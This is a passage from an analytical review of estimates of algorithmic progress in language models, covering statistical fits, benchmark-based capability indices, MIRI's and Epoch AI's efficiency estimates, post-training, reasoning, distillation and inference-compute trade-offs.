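The fit doesn't establish which kind of efficiency improved. On the central estimate, nearly all the progress in language models came from using data better. But α_y and β_y are negatively correlated across the resampled datasets, and neither differs reliably from zero, although their combined effect was positive in about 95% of resamples. For image classifiers, the central estimate was that most of the progress came from compute efficiency, but that split was uncertain too.

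Parker Whitfill, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), identifies a more serious problem. The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given date. In reality some are ahead of others, and their lead may be related to how much compute or data they use. Whitfill adds this unobserved difference, ε, to a simplified scaling law:

$$L = \frac{B}{(e^{\varepsilon} D)^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y t}$$

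A developer with a high ε gets more out of the same data. If ε is correlated with dataset size D, the fit does not properly separate the benefit of good methods from the benefit of a large dataset, a problem economists call omitted variable bias.

A simple hypothetical case shows how large the error can be. Suppose methods really become 2.5 times more data-efficient each year, and datasets also grow 2.5 times a year. Suppose also that developers who use ten times more data than others in the same year have methods that are twice as good. The fit then exaggerates the benefit of data, and with r for the true rate of progress, g for the growth of datasets and δ for the strength of the relationship, it reports

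$$\hat r = \frac{r - \delta g}{1+\delta} = \frac{0.916 - 0.301 \times 0.916}{1.301} \approx 0.49$$

This is only 1.6 times a year. If instead the developers with a tenth of the data have the methods that are twice as good, δ is negative and the fit gives 5.5 times a year. More models would not correct the error in either case, because it comes from which developers trained which models.

It isn't obvious which case is more realistic. Leading companies may have both the best methods and the largest budgets, which would make the published rate too low. But researchers with little compute have a strong reason to find efficient methods, and papers are more likely to report successes than failures.

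### Uneven reporting and tuning

The benchmark results also come from researchers who processed text and ran tests in different ways. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by 30% in one LSTM, the equivalent of more than three years of progress. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered perplexity on WikiText by a similar proportion, from 8.27 to 5.59. If such differences are random, they only add noise, but if practices improved over time, they inflate the estimated rate of progress. Ho and colleagues think most of the differences act as noise, and their estimate changed little when they checked for the effects of vocabulary and training text.

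Longer context, which gives the model more preceding text to use, could matter more. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth in context length lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Some of this reduction is also algorithmic progress, since new methods made long contexts practical. The fit also doesn't account for tuning. If researchers tuned recent models more carefully than old ones, the fit attributes the resulting gains to algorithmic progress.

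The definition of D has a larger effect. Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the dataset, so a model that makes 100 passes through its text has the same D as one that makes a single pass. But in the rule that compute is 6 × N × D, D must be the total number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Using dataset size therefore understates the compute of any model that made many passes, and some papers in the collection report 100 to 1,000 passes.

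Using tokens processed cuts the median halving time from 6.1 months to 3.0, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 22. This estimate excludes about 100 models whose number of passes over the training data is unknown. Assuming a single pass for those models lowers the median to 1.7 months, but the interval then includes negative values, so the data no longer show reliable progress. A compromise that gives repeated text less weight yields 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how it treats the missing pass counts.

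Ho and colleagues also tried a formula with total compute in place of separate terms for N and D. It gave halving times of 1 to 5 months, but they rejected it, partly because it treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with 10¹² of each. It also predicted held-out results less accurately than their preferred formula.

### One rate for every scale and year

A single rate is an average over models of very different sizes. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the fit averages over many performance targets instead of choosing one, and that it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because a separate rate for each year would have been too noisy. They warn against concluding that progress was constant.

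Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed over time. Splitting the period at the start of 2017 suggested much faster progress afterwards, but splits at other years showed only small differences. Letting the exponents themselves improve over time had little effect. In their error table, a formula that gives transformers their own exponents, while keeping steady yearly progress, has an error of 0.044, slightly lower than the preferred formula's 0.047. The published data are therefore consistent with the transformer's advantage growing with compute, but don't prove it.

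The estimated gain from the Chinchilla correction at large scale can depend heavily on how it is calculated. The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper estimated a gain of up to 4 times for a model the size of PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters. The final version lowers this to 1.6 times. Both estimates are far below the gain of about 18 times in *On the Origin*, which, unlike Ho and colleagues, didn't take the old loss from Kaplan's own formula.

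The fitted curves are also less reliable outside the range of most of the data. Between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, their slopes are similar to those that Kaplan and Hoffmann found, but above 10²² the three curves diverge. An extrapolation to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore depends on which curve is used. Another limitation is that the data end in 2023, before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning.

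### Ho's reassessment and what still rests on the fit

In February 2026 Anson Ho, first author on the language-model study, reassessed its result for Epoch AI. He now gives its central estimate as a 3-fold gain a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Fixing a bug that Whitfill had found in the code changed little. Ho calls the assumption of equal methods across developers clearly false and describes Whitfill's objection as potentially devastating. Relaxing the assumption could make the growth rate as much as 9 times slower. If that refers to the exponential rate, a halving time of 8 months would become six years, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 12% a year.

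Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, because different approaches, each with its own faults, all point to fast progress. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out, so it isn't a revision of that study's figure. It is also a personal judgement, and Ho admits that it might change from day to day. Nearly all the approaches he relies on use published models and uncertain compute figures, and these shared weaknesses make their agreement weaker evidence than it may seem.

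For recent models, researchers have largely replaced perplexity with scores on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used such scores in their 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper, and their estimates were higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The 2024 fit is still a standard source for the long-run rate of progress in pretraining, and several analyses of a software intelligence explosion take their rate, a factor of 3 a year, from it. Ho argues that replacing 3 with 10 would make an explosion look more likely in those analyses. But the analyses assume that research produces the gains without growth in training compute, and the 2024 fit can't be used to test that assumption because its formula gives the same rate of progress at every scale.

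## Estimates from the benchmark scores of released models

Developers publish benchmark scores for most models they release, including many whose pretraining loss they keep secret. Estimates from these scores tend to be higher than the factor of about 3 a year from the 2024 statistical fit, and they vary even more.

A single benchmark is useful only for comparing models within a narrow range of ability. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Researchers have to combine tests to follow progress over several years.

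### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A capability index links benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show which model is better, and that comparison helps show how much harder the hard test is than the easy one.

Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper fits all the links at once with its S-shaped curve. For example, a model with a capability of 2 would score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2, and 12% on one with the same slope and a difficulty of 3. The fit leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because they have too few links to the rest.

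Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, so one *Rosetta Stone* unit equals about 24 ECI points.

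A single score does not show where a developer's models are strong or weak. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI now also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026 it ranked GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also led in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change which model looks more capable and which developer seems to use compute better.

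To check whether developers train for the tests, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of frontier progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because the check covers benchmarks from 2024 onwards and a developer can train for a test without reporting the result.

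### From capability to training compute

Turning an index into an efficiency trend also requires k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. With the *Rosetta Stone* paper's average k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

That average, which lies behind the central estimate of about 6 times a year, comes from only 12 models, four in each Llama generation. The paper's other ways of estimating the rate give quite different results:

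| How the rate is estimated | k | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama generation | 0.18 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7–50 |
| Average k, with distilled models included | 0.163 | 5 | |
| k from all models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| One regression on date and compute | | 20 | 7–40 |

The first five rows follow the models that were the most capable at release. Llama 3.1 is the outlier among the generations because its k is low. Ho and colleagues can't explain the low value and distrust it, but they found no strong reason to leave it out.

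Using every model with known compute avoids relying on Llama, but it probably makes k too high, because gains from the better methods of newer models are counted as gains from compute. The regression includes the release date to try to separate the two. It gives 20 instead of 2.7, which shows how poorly the data separate compute from methods.

### Looking for the same score with less compute

Ho and colleagues also checked the result without using k. They took a narrow range of capability, such as 0.8 to 1.1 units, and found the first model in it. They then looked for models in the same range that used less compute than every earlier one. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line to them to estimate the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that capability.

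Ten ranges gave estimates from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The range from 1.3 to 1.6 gave a factor of 300 and the range from 1.4 to 1.7 gave a factor of 10, even though they mostly overlap. The width of the ranges can also distort the estimates. At the average k, two models built with identical methods but 0.3 units apart differ about sixfold in compute, so a later model can enter near the bottom of a range with much less compute and no better methods.

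The paper lists its results by range and names only one pair of models, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025 and has a capability of 2.51. GPT-5 came out 29 days later, used about a fifth of the training compute and has a capability of 2.65. Matching GPT-5 with Grok 4's methods would take more compute than Grok 4 used, because GPT-5 is 0.14 units ahead. At the average k, the compute-equivalent gain is

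$$5 \times e^{0.14/0.168} \approx 5 \times 2.3 \approx 11.5$$

The 11.5-fold gap mostly reflects differences between the two companies, which had probably existed for some time, rather than a month of progress in the field's methods. Treating even the fivefold saving as a month of progress would give a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. A line fitted to a few models can contain a smaller version of the same error, so Ho and colleagues consider this check less reliable than their main estimate.

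### MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

In December 2025, MIRI used a similar check as its main method, arguing that it needs fewer assumptions and uses more models than the 12 behind k. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmark scores. For each of 13 minimum scores, it finds each model that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had. It then fits a line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time. The main version uses only compute figures that Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

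| Minimum score | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16 times |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70 times |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11 times |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9 times |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210 times |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17 times |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26 times |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16 times |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000 times |

At scores of 50 and above, at most two models were on the line. The median over all the levels is 16-fold a year. The higher figure, 57, which MIRI rounds to 60, is a geometric mean with weights that the author chose by judgement. It depends heavily on the 30,000-fold rate at a score of 45, which comes from a line covering less than seven months of 2025. Without that level, the weighted mean is about 25. The median is the better summary of such scattered results.

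As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher. Training compute therefore fell about elevenfold between the two models, a rate of about 47-fold a year. The versions without post-training perform about equally well, so reasoning training can't explain the whole reduction.

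Other versions of the analysis mostly give between 10 and 100 times a year:

| Models used | Median | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 16 | 57 |
| Only "confident" compute figures | 13 | 47 |
| Every model with a compute figure | 70 | 55 |
| Only models since July 2024 | 17 | 71 |
| Without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 | 16 | 44 |

The method is very sensitive to errors in compute estimates because it selects the models with the lowest figures. If one estimate is far too low, that model can set the trend for a whole level. A few such errors led an early version of the analysis to give a figure of about 200 times a year. For the following year, the author expected a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

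### Objections to the fast estimate

One critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 accounted for most of the result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without them, and the critic withdrew the claim. But the critic was right that catching up with an inefficient model is easier than catching up with an efficient one of equal ability, and a single rate of progress doesn't show this difference.

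GPT-4 causes a similar problem at the lower levels. It scored 21.5, but it is the starting point for the lines at 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier and weaker models lacked either a score or a compute estimate. Some of those models probably reached 5 with less compute. The author gave the lowest levels less weight, and the overall result doesn't depend much on them.

Whether distillation counts as progress depends on the definition, because the small model's compute figure doesn't include the compute used for the stronger model. The author argues that catch-up progress should include distillation, since later developers can usually learn from existing models. This makes sense for predicting how abilities spread, but is less useful for predicting what a developer could do without access to a stronger model, which companies can restrict.

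The critic also pointed out that later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or on the questions themselves. The author agreed that this is an important limitation. The index includes tests of software tool use, which few developers trained for in 2023, so older models look weaker on it than they did on the tests of their own time. The author considers this acceptable if the question is how little compute developers need to reach the abilities that matter now.

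The two disagreed more about computation at answer time. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so they can reach a given score with less training but more computation per answer. In the Alibaba comparison, the newer model needed about 60 million output tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. The author estimated that running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. Training compute fell elevenfold, while the cost of using the model rose by about the same factor.

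The author thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because even a dangerous task would cost little to run. He or she cites a study in which a working cyberattack cost about $24. The critic replied that the cost matters for the hardest tasks models can do today. Both views are reasonable, but they address different questions. A compute threshold counts training compute, so the elevenfold fall still applies to it.

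By the end, their forecasts were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The author predicted that a year later some model would match that score with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 13 times less, but thought that this measure would overstate catch-up progress. Judging the forecasts now would require scores on the 2025 version of the index, because its mix of benchmarks changes over time.

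### Capability per parameter

People sometimes cite a rule called the densing law as evidence of even faster progress in training. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, find that the best models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.3 months, or 12-fold a year. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same test scores.

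To estimate N̂, the researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a formula for how the loss on correct answers falls with model size and training data. Most of these models were too small to do better than guessing on the tests, so the researchers used larger open models to work out what score corresponds to each loss. They assumed 1 trillion training tokens for the reference model, then calculated the density of 29 open models from their scores on five benchmarks. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral 7B, matched or beat it with 35% of the parameters.

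Density leaves out how much data a model trained on, so it can rise without any saving in training compute. For example, under the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with their published constants, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens reaches the same loss as one with about 82 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density relative to the larger one is therefore about 10, although both use identical methods. But the smaller model takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 50% more than the 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP the larger one takes.

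The densing law doesn't hold for every ability either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests factual knowledge in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the law held, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but the measured rise was about 1.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become much better at reasoning but store about as many facts per parameter as before. An ability that depends on recalling many specialist facts may therefore spread to small models more slowly than the law implies.

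### The price of a given performance

Falling prices are also easy to mistake for progress in training. GovAI cites a fall in the price of a fixed capability by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. A quick calculation in MIRI's analysis gives a median fall in price per token by a factor of 37 per year. Price per token does not reflect the full cost of reasoning models, because they use more tokens for each answer.

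*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measures the cost of completing a benchmark at a given score. It finds that for the best models, this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of the fall comes from competition between companies and from cheaper hardware. To remove these effects, the paper looks only at open models and divides by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a factor of about 3 a year. GovAI gives this factor as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

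Models can become more efficient to run while becoming less efficient to train. GovAI cites an estimate that a developer can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times more training compute.

GovAI nevertheless notes that the factor of 3.22 is close to the rate for pretraining, and combines the two into one estimate of efficiency progress. The similarity is more likely a coincidence, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues.

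### Rising scores and missing compute figures

Since early 2026, researchers have learned more about models' capabilities than about the compute used to achieve them. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. All 13 models on the faster trend come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which usually don't disclose their training compute.

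Without compute figures, the trend can't show how much methods have improved. In *Rosetta Stone* units, 14 points is about 0.59. At the average k, adding that much capability through compute alone would take 33 times more compute each year. Better methods contributed that full factor of 33 if the companies' training compute didn't grow, or a factor of 6.6 if it grew fivefold a year. The factor of 33 also depends on k, and becomes 19 with the value from Llama 2 or 134 with the value from Llama 3.1.

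Missing compute figures limit MIRI's method most at the top of the scale. For scores of 60 or more, the analysis had prices for 15 models but usable compute figures for only three. These gaps can bias the result in either direction. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made the estimated fall in compute at that level less steep. But other companies may have trained very efficient models without publishing the compute, and leaving those out would understate progress.

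The figures also largely exclude post-training. MIRI generally counts only pretraining compute, assuming that post-training adds less than 10% for most models, though Grok 4 is a known exception. Epoch AI finds too little public data to estimate how fast post-training compute has grown. Its comparison of gpt-oss-20b with older GPT models on MMLU implies that the pretraining compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of only 2 to 5 a year.

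*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest score that developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. The researchers fit this limit to earlier models, then test whether it holds for later ones. It barely changed on four of six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. A stable limit could mean that a benchmark is too easy or too hard to show progress, or that progress has been concentrated in a few skills. Ho and colleagues say that their own benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so their yearly factor of 6 may be too high for other abilities.

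## Gains from post-training, distillation and reasoning

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, which most post-training isn't meant to improve. In 2022 OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to make the answers more like those human raters preferred. The extra training took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining. The resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the original GPT-3 with 175 billion on three benchmarks, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, even though GPT-3 had taken over 130 times as much compute. Pretraining loss doesn't capture this gain, since two models with the same loss can end up with very different capabilities.

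### The 2023 survey of post-training gains

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 14 techniques for improving a model after pretraining and converted most of the benefits into compute-equivalent gains. They ran no experiments of their own. They took most of their figures from published results in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, so these figures are lower bounds.

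| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, fine-tuned to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought, a prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
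| LATS, a scaffold that tries and tests many solutions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

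Tools save training compute because the model doesn't have to learn the whole skill itself. Toolformer writes a calculator request in the middle of its answer, and a program runs the request and inserts the result. A scaffold is a program that calls the model many times and passes information between the calls. In LATS, the model proposes five next steps at each of up to eight stages and reflects on each proposal in a second call, for up to 80 calls in all. With this scaffold, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, although GPT-4 was trained with an estimated ten times as much compute.

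The gain is undefined for some scaffolds. One let GPT-4 plan chemical syntheses and run the laboratory equipment. A model without a scaffold can't do this, however much compute goes into pretraining it.

### Why one benchmark can mislead

Suppose a benchmark score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A technique that adds Δ points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

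$$\text{gain} = 10^{\Delta/s}$$

On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold, and GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. The formula therefore gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 10 points, the gain would have been about 8,000 with no change to LATS. A very large gain may mean only that extra pretraining barely helps on that benchmark.

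The estimated gain for Google's Minerva, the language model PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, varies widely between benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues used a straight-line fit to estimate it at 5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1,700 on the harder MATH benchmark. When the model answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, the MATH estimate rose to 1.2 million, which they consider implausible.

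The choice of benchmark can also favour the technique. InstructGPT's largest gain, over 3,900, is for human raters' preferences, which its reinforcement learning directly optimised. It gained nothing on many other language benchmarks. Researchers also have an incentive to publish the comparisons that make their method look best. For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single estimate and suspect that combining techniques gives much less than the product of the separate gains. Their evidence does support the weaker conclusion that post-training that used little compute often improved performance as much as 10 to 100 times more pretraining would have.

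### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

Post-training no longer always takes little compute. In the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so the total is at least 8, compared with 6 in pretraining.

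| Model or project | What the figure covers | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Post-training, in chip-hours | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3, 2024–2025 | Extra compute over the base model, estimated by outsiders | Under 20% |
| A full training pipeline described in May 2026 | Reinforcement learning, in chip-hours | 17% |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Post-training | Over 50% |
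| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | All training after the base model | 85% |

The first figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 5,000 chip-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million. The 17%, about 1.4 million chip-hours, comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use. Writing the attempts took most of those chip-hours, though it accounts for only about a quarter of the operations. Chips usually run well below their top speed when they produce text one token at a time, so reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP was probably lower than 17%.

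Cursor, a coding software company, makes a series of programming models called Composer. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports 20 times more reinforcement learning than for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. Composer 2.5 started from another developer's open model, and Cursor's further training made up 85% of the total compute. Counting only the base model's pretraining would therefore underestimate Composer 2.5's training compute by a factor of nearly 7. The Composer models are specialised, so further training may make up a smaller share of compute for general-purpose models.

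The largest AI companies publish too little to show how much of their progress comes from post-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of gains. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* says it is very possible that o3 used the later GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, a measure based on pretraining would have shown no progress at OpenAI in that period.

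Published compute totals can also leave out a good deal of work. Epoch AI's September 2025 analysis of GPT-5 counts only the final training run, and notes that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Leaving out experiments matters more as post-training grows. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because the theory of reinforcement learning is less developed than the theory of pretraining.

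### How pretraining and reinforcement learning interact

Pretraining gains still matter for the finished model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) tested this with chess, where small models are informative and a program can check every move. Models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) also reports that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning.

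For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. A weak model rarely solves a puzzle, so it has few successes to learn from. Epoch AI similarly argues that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a language model as small as GPT-2. The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training therefore depends on scale, as the transformer's does.

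The gains from one reinforcement learning method over another also depend on how much compute is used. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that methods level off at different maximum scores, and that a method that looks better with a little compute can be worse with a lot. If the older method levels off below the newer one's score, no amount of compute would let it match that score, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

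### What reasoning training added

The most direct estimate for reasoning models comes from Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI, in August 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much as it had used. Across that benchmark and two mathematics tests, the early reasoning models had gains equivalent to around 10 times as much pretraining compute.

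Ho and Berg found a similar central figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100. The estimates assume that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic's description suggests but doesn't confirm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, the long chain of reasoning it writes before answering. Comparing the two modes, they attribute about half of the gain to training and half to extended thinking. Because gains multiply, each half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2.

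The half of the gain that came from training also involved some extra computation per answer. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning extended thinking on multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

The gain also varies by subject. With the largest thinking budget, it was four times higher on a mathematics competition test than on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken. Maths problems are easy to train on because a program can check the answers, and benchmarks tend to contain problems that can be checked this way. The factor of 10 is therefore probably too high for work that is hard to check.

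It also measures a single improvement rather than a yearly rate. Whether developers can repeat it depends partly on how much further they can scale up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected the returns to stay high for at least a year. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He argues that such increases were practical only because developers started from a very low base.

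Simple arithmetic supports Ord's point about the base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a hundredfold increase roughly doubles the total. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by about 50. But Ord's exchange rate applies to the methods behind a few OpenAI models, and better methods could improve it.

### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

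In distillation, the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, so the apparent gain of more than 30 times is overstated.

The gain credited to Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters, depends heavily on which compute is counted. Microsoft researchers fine-tuned it on about 6 million detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that pretraining took 8 × 10²² FLOP and fine-tuning 2.2 × 10²¹, a total of about 8.2 × 10²². They estimate that ChatGPT's training took about 10 times as much compute (range 4 to 24), so Orca's apparent gain is about tenfold.

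The next cost to add is the generated data. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 6 million answers come to 6 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4, so suppose for simplicity that one teacher with 400 billion active parameters wrote them all. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token,

$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (6 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 6% of Orca's own training compute. Training its teacher, GPT-4, took far more, an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

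| What the count includes | Total, FLOP | Gain over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Orca's own training | 8.2 × 10²² | 10 |
| Plus the generated answers | 8.7 × 10²² | 9.4 |
| Plus 1% of the teacher's training | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9 |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.04 |

Orca took about 24 times more compute than ChatGPT if all of the teacher's compute is counted. The third row would apply if a hundred similar projects each counted an equal share of the teacher's compute.

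The right total depends on the question. The second row suits forecasts of how abilities spread, and the last row applies to a developer with no access to a stronger model. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds face the same choice when they decide how to count synthetic data.

Many real cases are more complicated than Orca. During post-training, DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 series. According to Epoch AI, that teacher was based on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's own training, excluding the teacher's. Distillation may also occur at the frontier. Epoch AI sees some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

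Some of the benefit of generated data comes from checking it, rather than from the teacher model. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model solved 7.5% of a set of programming puzzles. Fine-tuning it on a larger model's solutions raised this to 21.5%. When the researchers first ran the solutions and kept only the correct ones, it rose to 38.2%. Checking the solutions more than doubled the improvement, and running short programs takes very little compute.

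### Trading training compute for computation per answer

A model can score higher by using more computation when it answers, with no change to its parameters or training compute. One way is to reason at greater length. Each token of reasoning takes another pass through the network, and the model can use what it has already written to keep track of intermediate results, detect mistakes or try another approach. Another way is to generate many separate answers, from which a program picks one. Both methods have limits. For example, sampling more answers helps only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and there is a way to identify it.

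AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system, could make up for less training compute by using more compute per problem. Davidson and colleagues report that a version with about 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger version took about 100 times more compute to train. Each attempt by the smaller version used about 30 times less compute, so making a thousand times as many attempts took only about 33 times more compute per problem.

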